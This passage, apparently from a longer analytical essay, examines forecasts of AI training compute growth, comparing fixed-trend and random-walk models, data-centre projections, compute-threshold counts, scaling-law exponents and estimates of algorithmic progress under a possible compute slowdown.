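The first results are ahead of this extrapolation. For June 2026, the paper projected a leading cluster with the computing power of 500,000 H100s, drawing 600 megawatts and containing $14 billion of hardware. Epoch AI's site estimates put Meta's Prometheus data centre at 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May. New Carlisle had roughly 700,000, with a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion. The cost figures aren't directly comparable because the projection covers only hardware, but adding the paper's allowance for buildings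 would raise the projected cost to only $20 billion. The computing figures may also use different number formats.

Companies' plans are also ahead of the projection. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, while the extrapolation gives 3 million for June 2028. If Hyperion meets that plan, the largest site would then need to grow only about 2x a year to reach the 20 million projected for 2030. Plans can slip, but Hyperion would still be ahead of the projection if it reached its planned size five months late.

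The larger problem is that this cluster would be too small for the training runs on the fitted line. Its projected speed is 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation, a nine-month run finishing in early 2031 would use about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is roughly 330 times Grok 4's training compute, or growth of 2.8x a year. Growth of 4x a year would have reached 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP by then, almost eight times as much.

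Longer training runs explain part of the mismatch. If run length keeps growing 1.4x a year, the largest runs in 2030 may last 16 months, well past the economic limit, according to the paper. The paper's growth rate for cluster speed, 2.5x a year, includes government machines, while the speed of company-owned clusters grew 2.7x a year. Multiplying 2.7 by 1.4 for longer runs gives 3.8x, so even with no limit on training time, the cluster trend wouldn't sustain 5x a year in 16-bit arithmetic.

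Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would double the cluster's speed, but it would still provide only about a quarter of the compute required. To close the gap, a developer would have to train across four such clusters, which together would need 36 gigawatts of power. Spreading a run over several sites makes it easier to find enough power at each site, but it doesn't reduce the total needed.

Multi-site training has probably happened already. The paper cites reports that Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 across several supercomputers. If so, the technique is closer to the frontier than Epoch AI's account implies. Transformer describes training across linked sites as less efficient than using a single cluster, but some loss would be acceptable if the alternative were leaving chips out of the run.

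Construction time makes the near future somewhat more predictable. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so any large site opening before late 2028 should already be under construction or close to it. Epoch AI expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until late 2027. If the largest training runs stay on one site, training compute could therefore stall that year and then jump, even if growth over the whole period matches the trend.

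The delay also forces companies to commit money early. If costs grow 3.5x a year, a developer planning a site today must build for training runs costing about 12 times as much as current ones. A company that doubts its future revenue may build a smaller site, and it can't expand quickly if demand turns out to be high.

### How large the error could be

Small differences in the growth rate become large differences in the forecast. After five years, growth of 5x a year gives three times as much compute as growth of 4x. In 2024, Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in the training compute of the largest language models since mid-2020 was 3.1x to 7.3x a year. At those two rates, the five-year forecasts differ by a factor of about 70.

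Even that range assumes that compute follows a fixed trend, and that the only uncertainty is about its slope. The alternative is the random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs. Applied to training compute, the two models are

ln C(t) = a + gt + e(t) for a fixed trend

ln C(t) = ln C(t − 1) + g + n(t) for a random walk

where e(t) is a temporary error and n(t) a lasting shock. On a fixed trend, a forecaster should expect compute to return to the line. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest value and adds g for each year ahead, even if that value is far from the old line.

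If the yearly shocks are independent and have standard deviation K, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows g exactly. The second comes from error in estimating the yearly rate g, which is multiplied by the number of years forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For shorter forecasts, future shocks matter more, and an interval for the growth rate does not include them. Estimating K from a short record adds further uncertainty.

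Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk model by fitting it to five years of changes in a technology's cost, forecasting the years that followed, and repeating this from each past year. They made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the model predicts, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that tend to continue in the same direction the next year. The method can give probabilities instead of a single line, and they used it to put the chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%.

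The table applies their formula to training compute, using six yearly changes and an assumed shock of 0.2 OOM a year. The formula gives compute a 90% probability of being within the listed factor of the central forecast, above or below.

| Years ahead | Fixed trend, 4x to 6x a year | Fixed trend, 3.1x to 7.3x a year | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
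| 5 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 72 | 120 |

The random walk gives much wider ranges than a fixed trend in the first few years, when a forecaster might feel most confident. The fixed-trend ranges cover only the position of the line, and individual models would scatter around it.

Even the last column may understate the uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. At a growth rate of 5x a year, their two fitted relationships imply yearly shocks of about 0.3 and 0.5 OOM. The smaller of these would raise the five-year factor from 17 to about 80. This extrapolates far beyond their data, because even the fastest technology they studied, DNA sequencing, improved at about half that rate. They also studied costs, while training compute depends mostly on how much companies decide to spend.

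Forecasting from a variable other than time might not reduce the error much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

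A random walk also has its own weakness when applied to AI models. Its estimate of g is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last values in the record, and its forecast starts from the last value. That works for a technology whose cost can be measured fairly well each year, but the latest AI model may be an outlier or have a bad compute estimate. In 2018, a forecast starting from AlphaGo Zero would have carried the whole 200-fold error forward.

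The record for the largest training run doesn't fit either model well. Growth of 5x a year would have raised it 125-fold in the three years to September 2019, but it rose by only a third. It therefore fell short by a factor of 94, while the random walk in the table would allow a factor of about 7 over three years. The record then jumped 36-fold in eight months and made up most of the shortfall, as expected if compute were returning to a fixed trend. A better model would combine a slowly wandering trend with temporary departures from it.

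Neither model allows g to change. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that technologies' growth rates sometimes change abruptly, but found that these changes weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Training compute has had a far larger change. In 2010, a random walk based on the previous 58 years, with the same 0.2 OOM shocks, would have given a 12-year forecast with a margin of error of a factor of about 19 either way. By 2022, the fitted line was almost three million times higher than the old growth rate implied.

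Their accuracy results may also make trend forecasting in general look more reliable than it is. Of the 66 technologies in their data, they excluded 13 that hadn't shown a statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They chose which technologies to exclude using the full record, which a forecaster in the past wouldn't have had. Expert judgement isn't a safe replacement, since for several decades experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

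Knowledge of supply can narrow the forecast range for training compute. Extending growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 gives 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP for July 2030, and the random walk in the table gives a 90% range of 9 × 10²⁸ to 2.6 × 10³¹. Reaching the top of that range would require more than 150 of the projected 9-gigawatt clusters running for nine months in 16-bit arithmetic. A nine-month run on one of them would be near the bottom. The range is symmetric around the extended line on a log scale, but shortages of money and power make its upper half much less likely, so most of the probability should lie below the line.

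## What the growth rate does in forecasts of AI progress

People usually forecast training compute to estimate when a model will cross a legal threshold or how quickly models will improve, and both estimates depend on g. Estimating a threshold date requires little more than g and a starting level of compute. Predicting performance is harder because it also requires estimating how extra compute affects performance and how much past progress came from better algorithms.

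### Threshold dates

If the largest training run uses C FLOP today and grows at rate g, it reaches a higher level C* after

t = ln(C* / C) / g

years. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be 20 times larger, and ln 20 is 3.0. Getting there takes 1.9 years at 5x a year (g = 1.61) and 2.4 years at 3.5x (g = 1.25). Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the two dates are May 2027 and about December 2027.

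An error in the starting level shifts every projected date by the same amount, but an error in the growth rate g shifts the dates for more distant thresholds more. The dates projected from the two growth rates differ by six months for 10²⁸ FLOP and by 16 months for 10³⁰ FLOP.

### How many models cross a threshold

The formula gives a date only for the first model to cross a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates how many will follow. It projects the largest training run of each year from spending, hardware price-performance and training time. It then places the year's other notable models below that run, using the historical distribution of compute relative to the largest run, and counts the models above the threshold.

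A forecast of how many models a law with a compute threshold will cover needs an assumption about how many models come close to the largest run. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the models within a factor of ten of that run are evenly spaced on a log scale. About half of those models cross the threshold, because it is about half an order of magnitude below the largest run. With the same growth rate, the law would cover about three models if there are six in that range and about fifteen if there are thirty.

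In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6x a year, the number of notable models released each year grows 18%, and the number within a factor of ten of the largest run grows 11%. About 10 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The other two scenarios use different assumptions about spending and both model counts.

| Scenario | Largest cluster, 2030 | Models near the largest run, 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | First above 10²⁸ FLOP |
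|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 68 | 61 | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 162 | 235 | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 310 | 528 | 2027 |

The number of models near the largest run has the most effect on the count of models above 10²⁶ FLOP in the first few years. By 2030, 10²⁶ FLOP is an average amount of compute in the median scenario, so most models that exceed it are far from the frontier. The total number of models and the shape of the distribution then matter more. Using the distribution from 2017 instead of the one from 2010 can change the count by up to a factor of two.

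These counts are too low for thresholds far below the frontier, since they include only notable models. When Epoch AI published the projection, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. The projection also counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one model, while a law might count them separately.

### From compute to loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. Experiments have found that loss falls with training compute roughly as

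L = L∞ + B·C^(−α)

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute developers use because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the reducible loss. Substituting C = C0·e^(gt) gives

reducible loss = B·C0^(−α)·e^(−αgt)

Exponential growth in compute therefore makes reducible loss fall exponentially over time, at rate αg. With α = 0.05 and compute growing 5x a year, αg is 0.08, so reducible loss falls by about 8% a year and takes almost nine years to halve.

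The exponent of 0.05 is a historical estimate, and other studies give different values. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 for small modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced. They also cite 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who used different text and split it into tokens differently. The table assumes compute growth of 5x a year.

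| Exponent α | Yearly fall in reducible loss | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 8.6 years |
| 0.067 | 10% | 6.4 years |
| 0.093 | 14% | 4.6 years |
| 0.154 | 22% | 2.8 years |

Total loss falls much more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the irreducible part at about 1.9 for their data. If a model's total loss were 2.2, a 14% fall in the reducible part would lower the total to about 2.16, an improvement of 2%.

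A 2% improvement in loss can still accompany a large change in what a model can do. One measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task (in the time skilled people need for it) that a model completes in half of its attempts. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that the horizon rises with compute to the power 0.454 if algorithms stay the same. Five times as much compute would then slightly more than double the horizon.

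The time horizon is also a limited guide to usefulness. METR (2026), the nonprofit that devised it, warns that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is training compute C multiplied by A, the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. The growth rates add, as they do for chips and training time, so effective compute grows at rate g + g_A, where g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

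The standard historical estimate of g_A comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a scaling law to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, treating each year as equivalent to a fixed percentage increase in model size and training data. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or grew 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x).

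If training compute grows 5x a year, effective compute grows about 13x a year, and training compute accounts for 62% of that growth on a log scale. Given the uncertainty in the estimate for algorithms alone, effective compute could grow anywhere from 9x to 32x a year.

Estimates from late 2025 have an even wider range. The intervals in the last two rows are wide mainly because few models are suitable for the method, which compares models of different sizes trained in the same way.

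| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 1.8x to 2.6x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 1x to 50x |

The range for Gundlach and colleagues shows how the result changes if the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents is 25% smaller or larger, so it isn't a confidence interval. The last row is from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) obtained 5x, 4x and 20x from three generations of Meta's Llama models. They distrust the 20x but had no strong reason to leave it out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly concludes that the gain is several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but that the estimates rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions.

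Forecasters often multiply the growth rate of training compute by the rate of algorithmic progress and project the result forward. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of rapid AI progress, combines compute growth of 4.5x a year with algorithmic gains of 3x a year, so effective compute grows more than 10x a year. In its slower scenario, limits on power and other inputs hold compute growth to 2.5x a year over a decade. The paper assumes that algorithmic progress slows in proportion, to about 2x a year, so effective compute grows 5x a year. Over ten years, effective compute would rise 10 million-fold, compared with 200 billion-fold at the current rates. Much of that gap depends on whether algorithmic progress would slow along with compute growth.

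### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

Suppose that performance P rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute:

P = constant + k(ln C + g_A·t)

If training compute has followed the exponential model exactly, ln C is a straight line in time, and the equation becomes

P = another constant + k(g + g_A)·t

The record then determines only the product k(g + g_A), because faster algorithmic progress with a smaller effect of compute would produce the same data as slower progress with a larger effect.

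On the capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. If compute grew 5x a year, each of these combinations gives that result:

| Effect of compute, k | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|
| 0.34 | none |
| 0.20 | 3.1x |
| 0.168 | 5.3x |
| 0.12 | 20x |

Regressing performance on both compute and date can't choose between the rows. It can estimate k only from models that used more or less compute than the trend for their date. If e_i is the distance of model i from the compute trend line, the estimate is

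k = Σ e_i·P_i / Σ e_i²

and its standard error is inversely proportional to √Σ e_i². Models exactly on the line contribute nothing, however many there are. Notable models scatter about twice as widely around their trend as frontier models do, so they should give an estimate of k about twice as precise for the same number of models. A forum discussion, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, likewise notes that models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would help the analysis most.

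Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could use such departures, but they acknowledge that developers tended to improve their algorithms while scaling up, which makes the two contributions hard to separate.

Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that departures from the trend can also be misleading, because developers choose how much compute to use and the choice may depend on how good their algorithms are. If the developers with the best algorithms also train the largest models, those models will do well partly because of the algorithms. The regression will attribute that part of their performance to compute, making k too high and algorithmic progress too low. If better algorithms go with smaller training runs, the errors are reversed. Gundlach and colleagues read Whitfill's argument as implying that correcting for this bias could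 cut estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

Comparing models from one family avoids much of this problem. Meta trained the Llama 3.1 models with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of compute, so differences between them mostly reflect scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k this way, then used it to estimate algorithmic progress across all developers. They still had to assume that compute has the same effect in other families, and that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

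Gundlach and colleagues found evidence against the second assumption. In their experiments, a transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of an LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, but only 1/29 to reach a lower one. The advantage of this single invention grew with the size of the training run, which would look like steady algorithmic progress when plotted over time. On a log scale, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to changes whose benefits depend on scale.

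The measured rate also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. For one sequence of ever-larger transformers, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency rises 63% a year compared with LSTMs, and not at all compared with ordinary transformers. The main weakness is that their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute to get results for 2023. They also left out most improvements in training data. But if they are even partly right, some of what researchers call algorithmic progress results from g and would slow if g fell.

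### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, and that developers find better algorithms by running experiments:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. In the second equation, algorithmic efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments speed up progress, but past progress makes new ideas harder to find. The rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run g_A equals λ/β times the growth rate of E.

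They also assume that experiments and final training runs take constant shares of research and development compute. All three then grow at the same rate g, which gives

growth rate of Y = (effect of training compute on Y) × (1 + λ/β) × g

where the first factor is the power of 0.454 mentioned earlier. Since compute and the time horizon both appear to have grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that this factor is constant too. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

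The forecast depends heavily on the assumption about algorithms. With their estimates of 0.454 and 3.5x a year for algorithms, a horizon that doubles every seven months implies compute growth of about 3.9x a year. If compute growth slowed to 2x a year, half the growth rate, the horizon would double every 14 months under their model. If algorithms kept improving 3.5x a year regardless, the horizon would double every 9.4 months.

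Whitfill, Snodin and Becker based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–30 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028, then more slowly. AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

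Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress comes after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, each remaining doubling takes seven months longer, so a milestone six doublings away arrives three and a half years late. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it has more doublings left to reach the same task length when growth slows, and the delay is longer.

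### Does progress slow in proportion?

Past trends alone can't test the proportional rule. If compute and time horizons both grew steadily, the data would fit equally well with algorithms improving independently of compute, for the reason given above.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested one part of the model. They plotted time horizon against training compute for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, using 30 data points across several benchmarks. One slope shared by all combinations of family and benchmark explained 91% of the variation within each combination, or 95% after they adjusted for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. This supports a constant effect of compute across about four orders of magnitude. It provides no evidence that algorithmic progress would slow if experiments did, because the methods within each family hardly change.

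The points also level off at the top, which suggests that extra compute might bring smaller gains at larger scales. When Whitfill, Snodin and Becker allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Both figures are weakly supported because they rest on only two model families.

A better test of the proportional rule is whether progress has changed speed when compute growth hasn't. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capabilities of the best models grew 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. They also cite evidence that the doubling time for time horizons fell from about seven months to four in 2024. To match that change under the proportional rule, compute growth would have had to jump from 5x a year to about 17x. The compute record shows no such jump, and OpenAI's spending on research and development compute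 was projected to less than double from 2024 to 2025.

Ho, Denain and colleagues think reasoning models probably explain the faster progress. The evidence for an acceleration isn't conclusive, since their method also detected one in 38% of simulated datasets that had none. If the acceleration is real, a new training method changed the relationship between compute and progress within about a year, and another new method could offset part of a future slowdown.

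Leaving researchers out of the model matters less than it might seem. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tried a version in which human labour has twice the weight of compute in finding better algorithms. Halving compute growth still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6x a year, so it contributed little of the growth.

That result could change if AI systems took over much of the research. The supply of research labour could then grow as fast as AI improved, and better algorithms could speed up the search for still better ones without more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume this won't happen, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives about even odds that such a feedback loop would accelerate progress. In its faster scenario, training compute still grows only 2.5x a year, but effective compute rises roughly a trillion-fold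 in a decade. Growth in training compute would account for only four of those twelve orders of magnitude.
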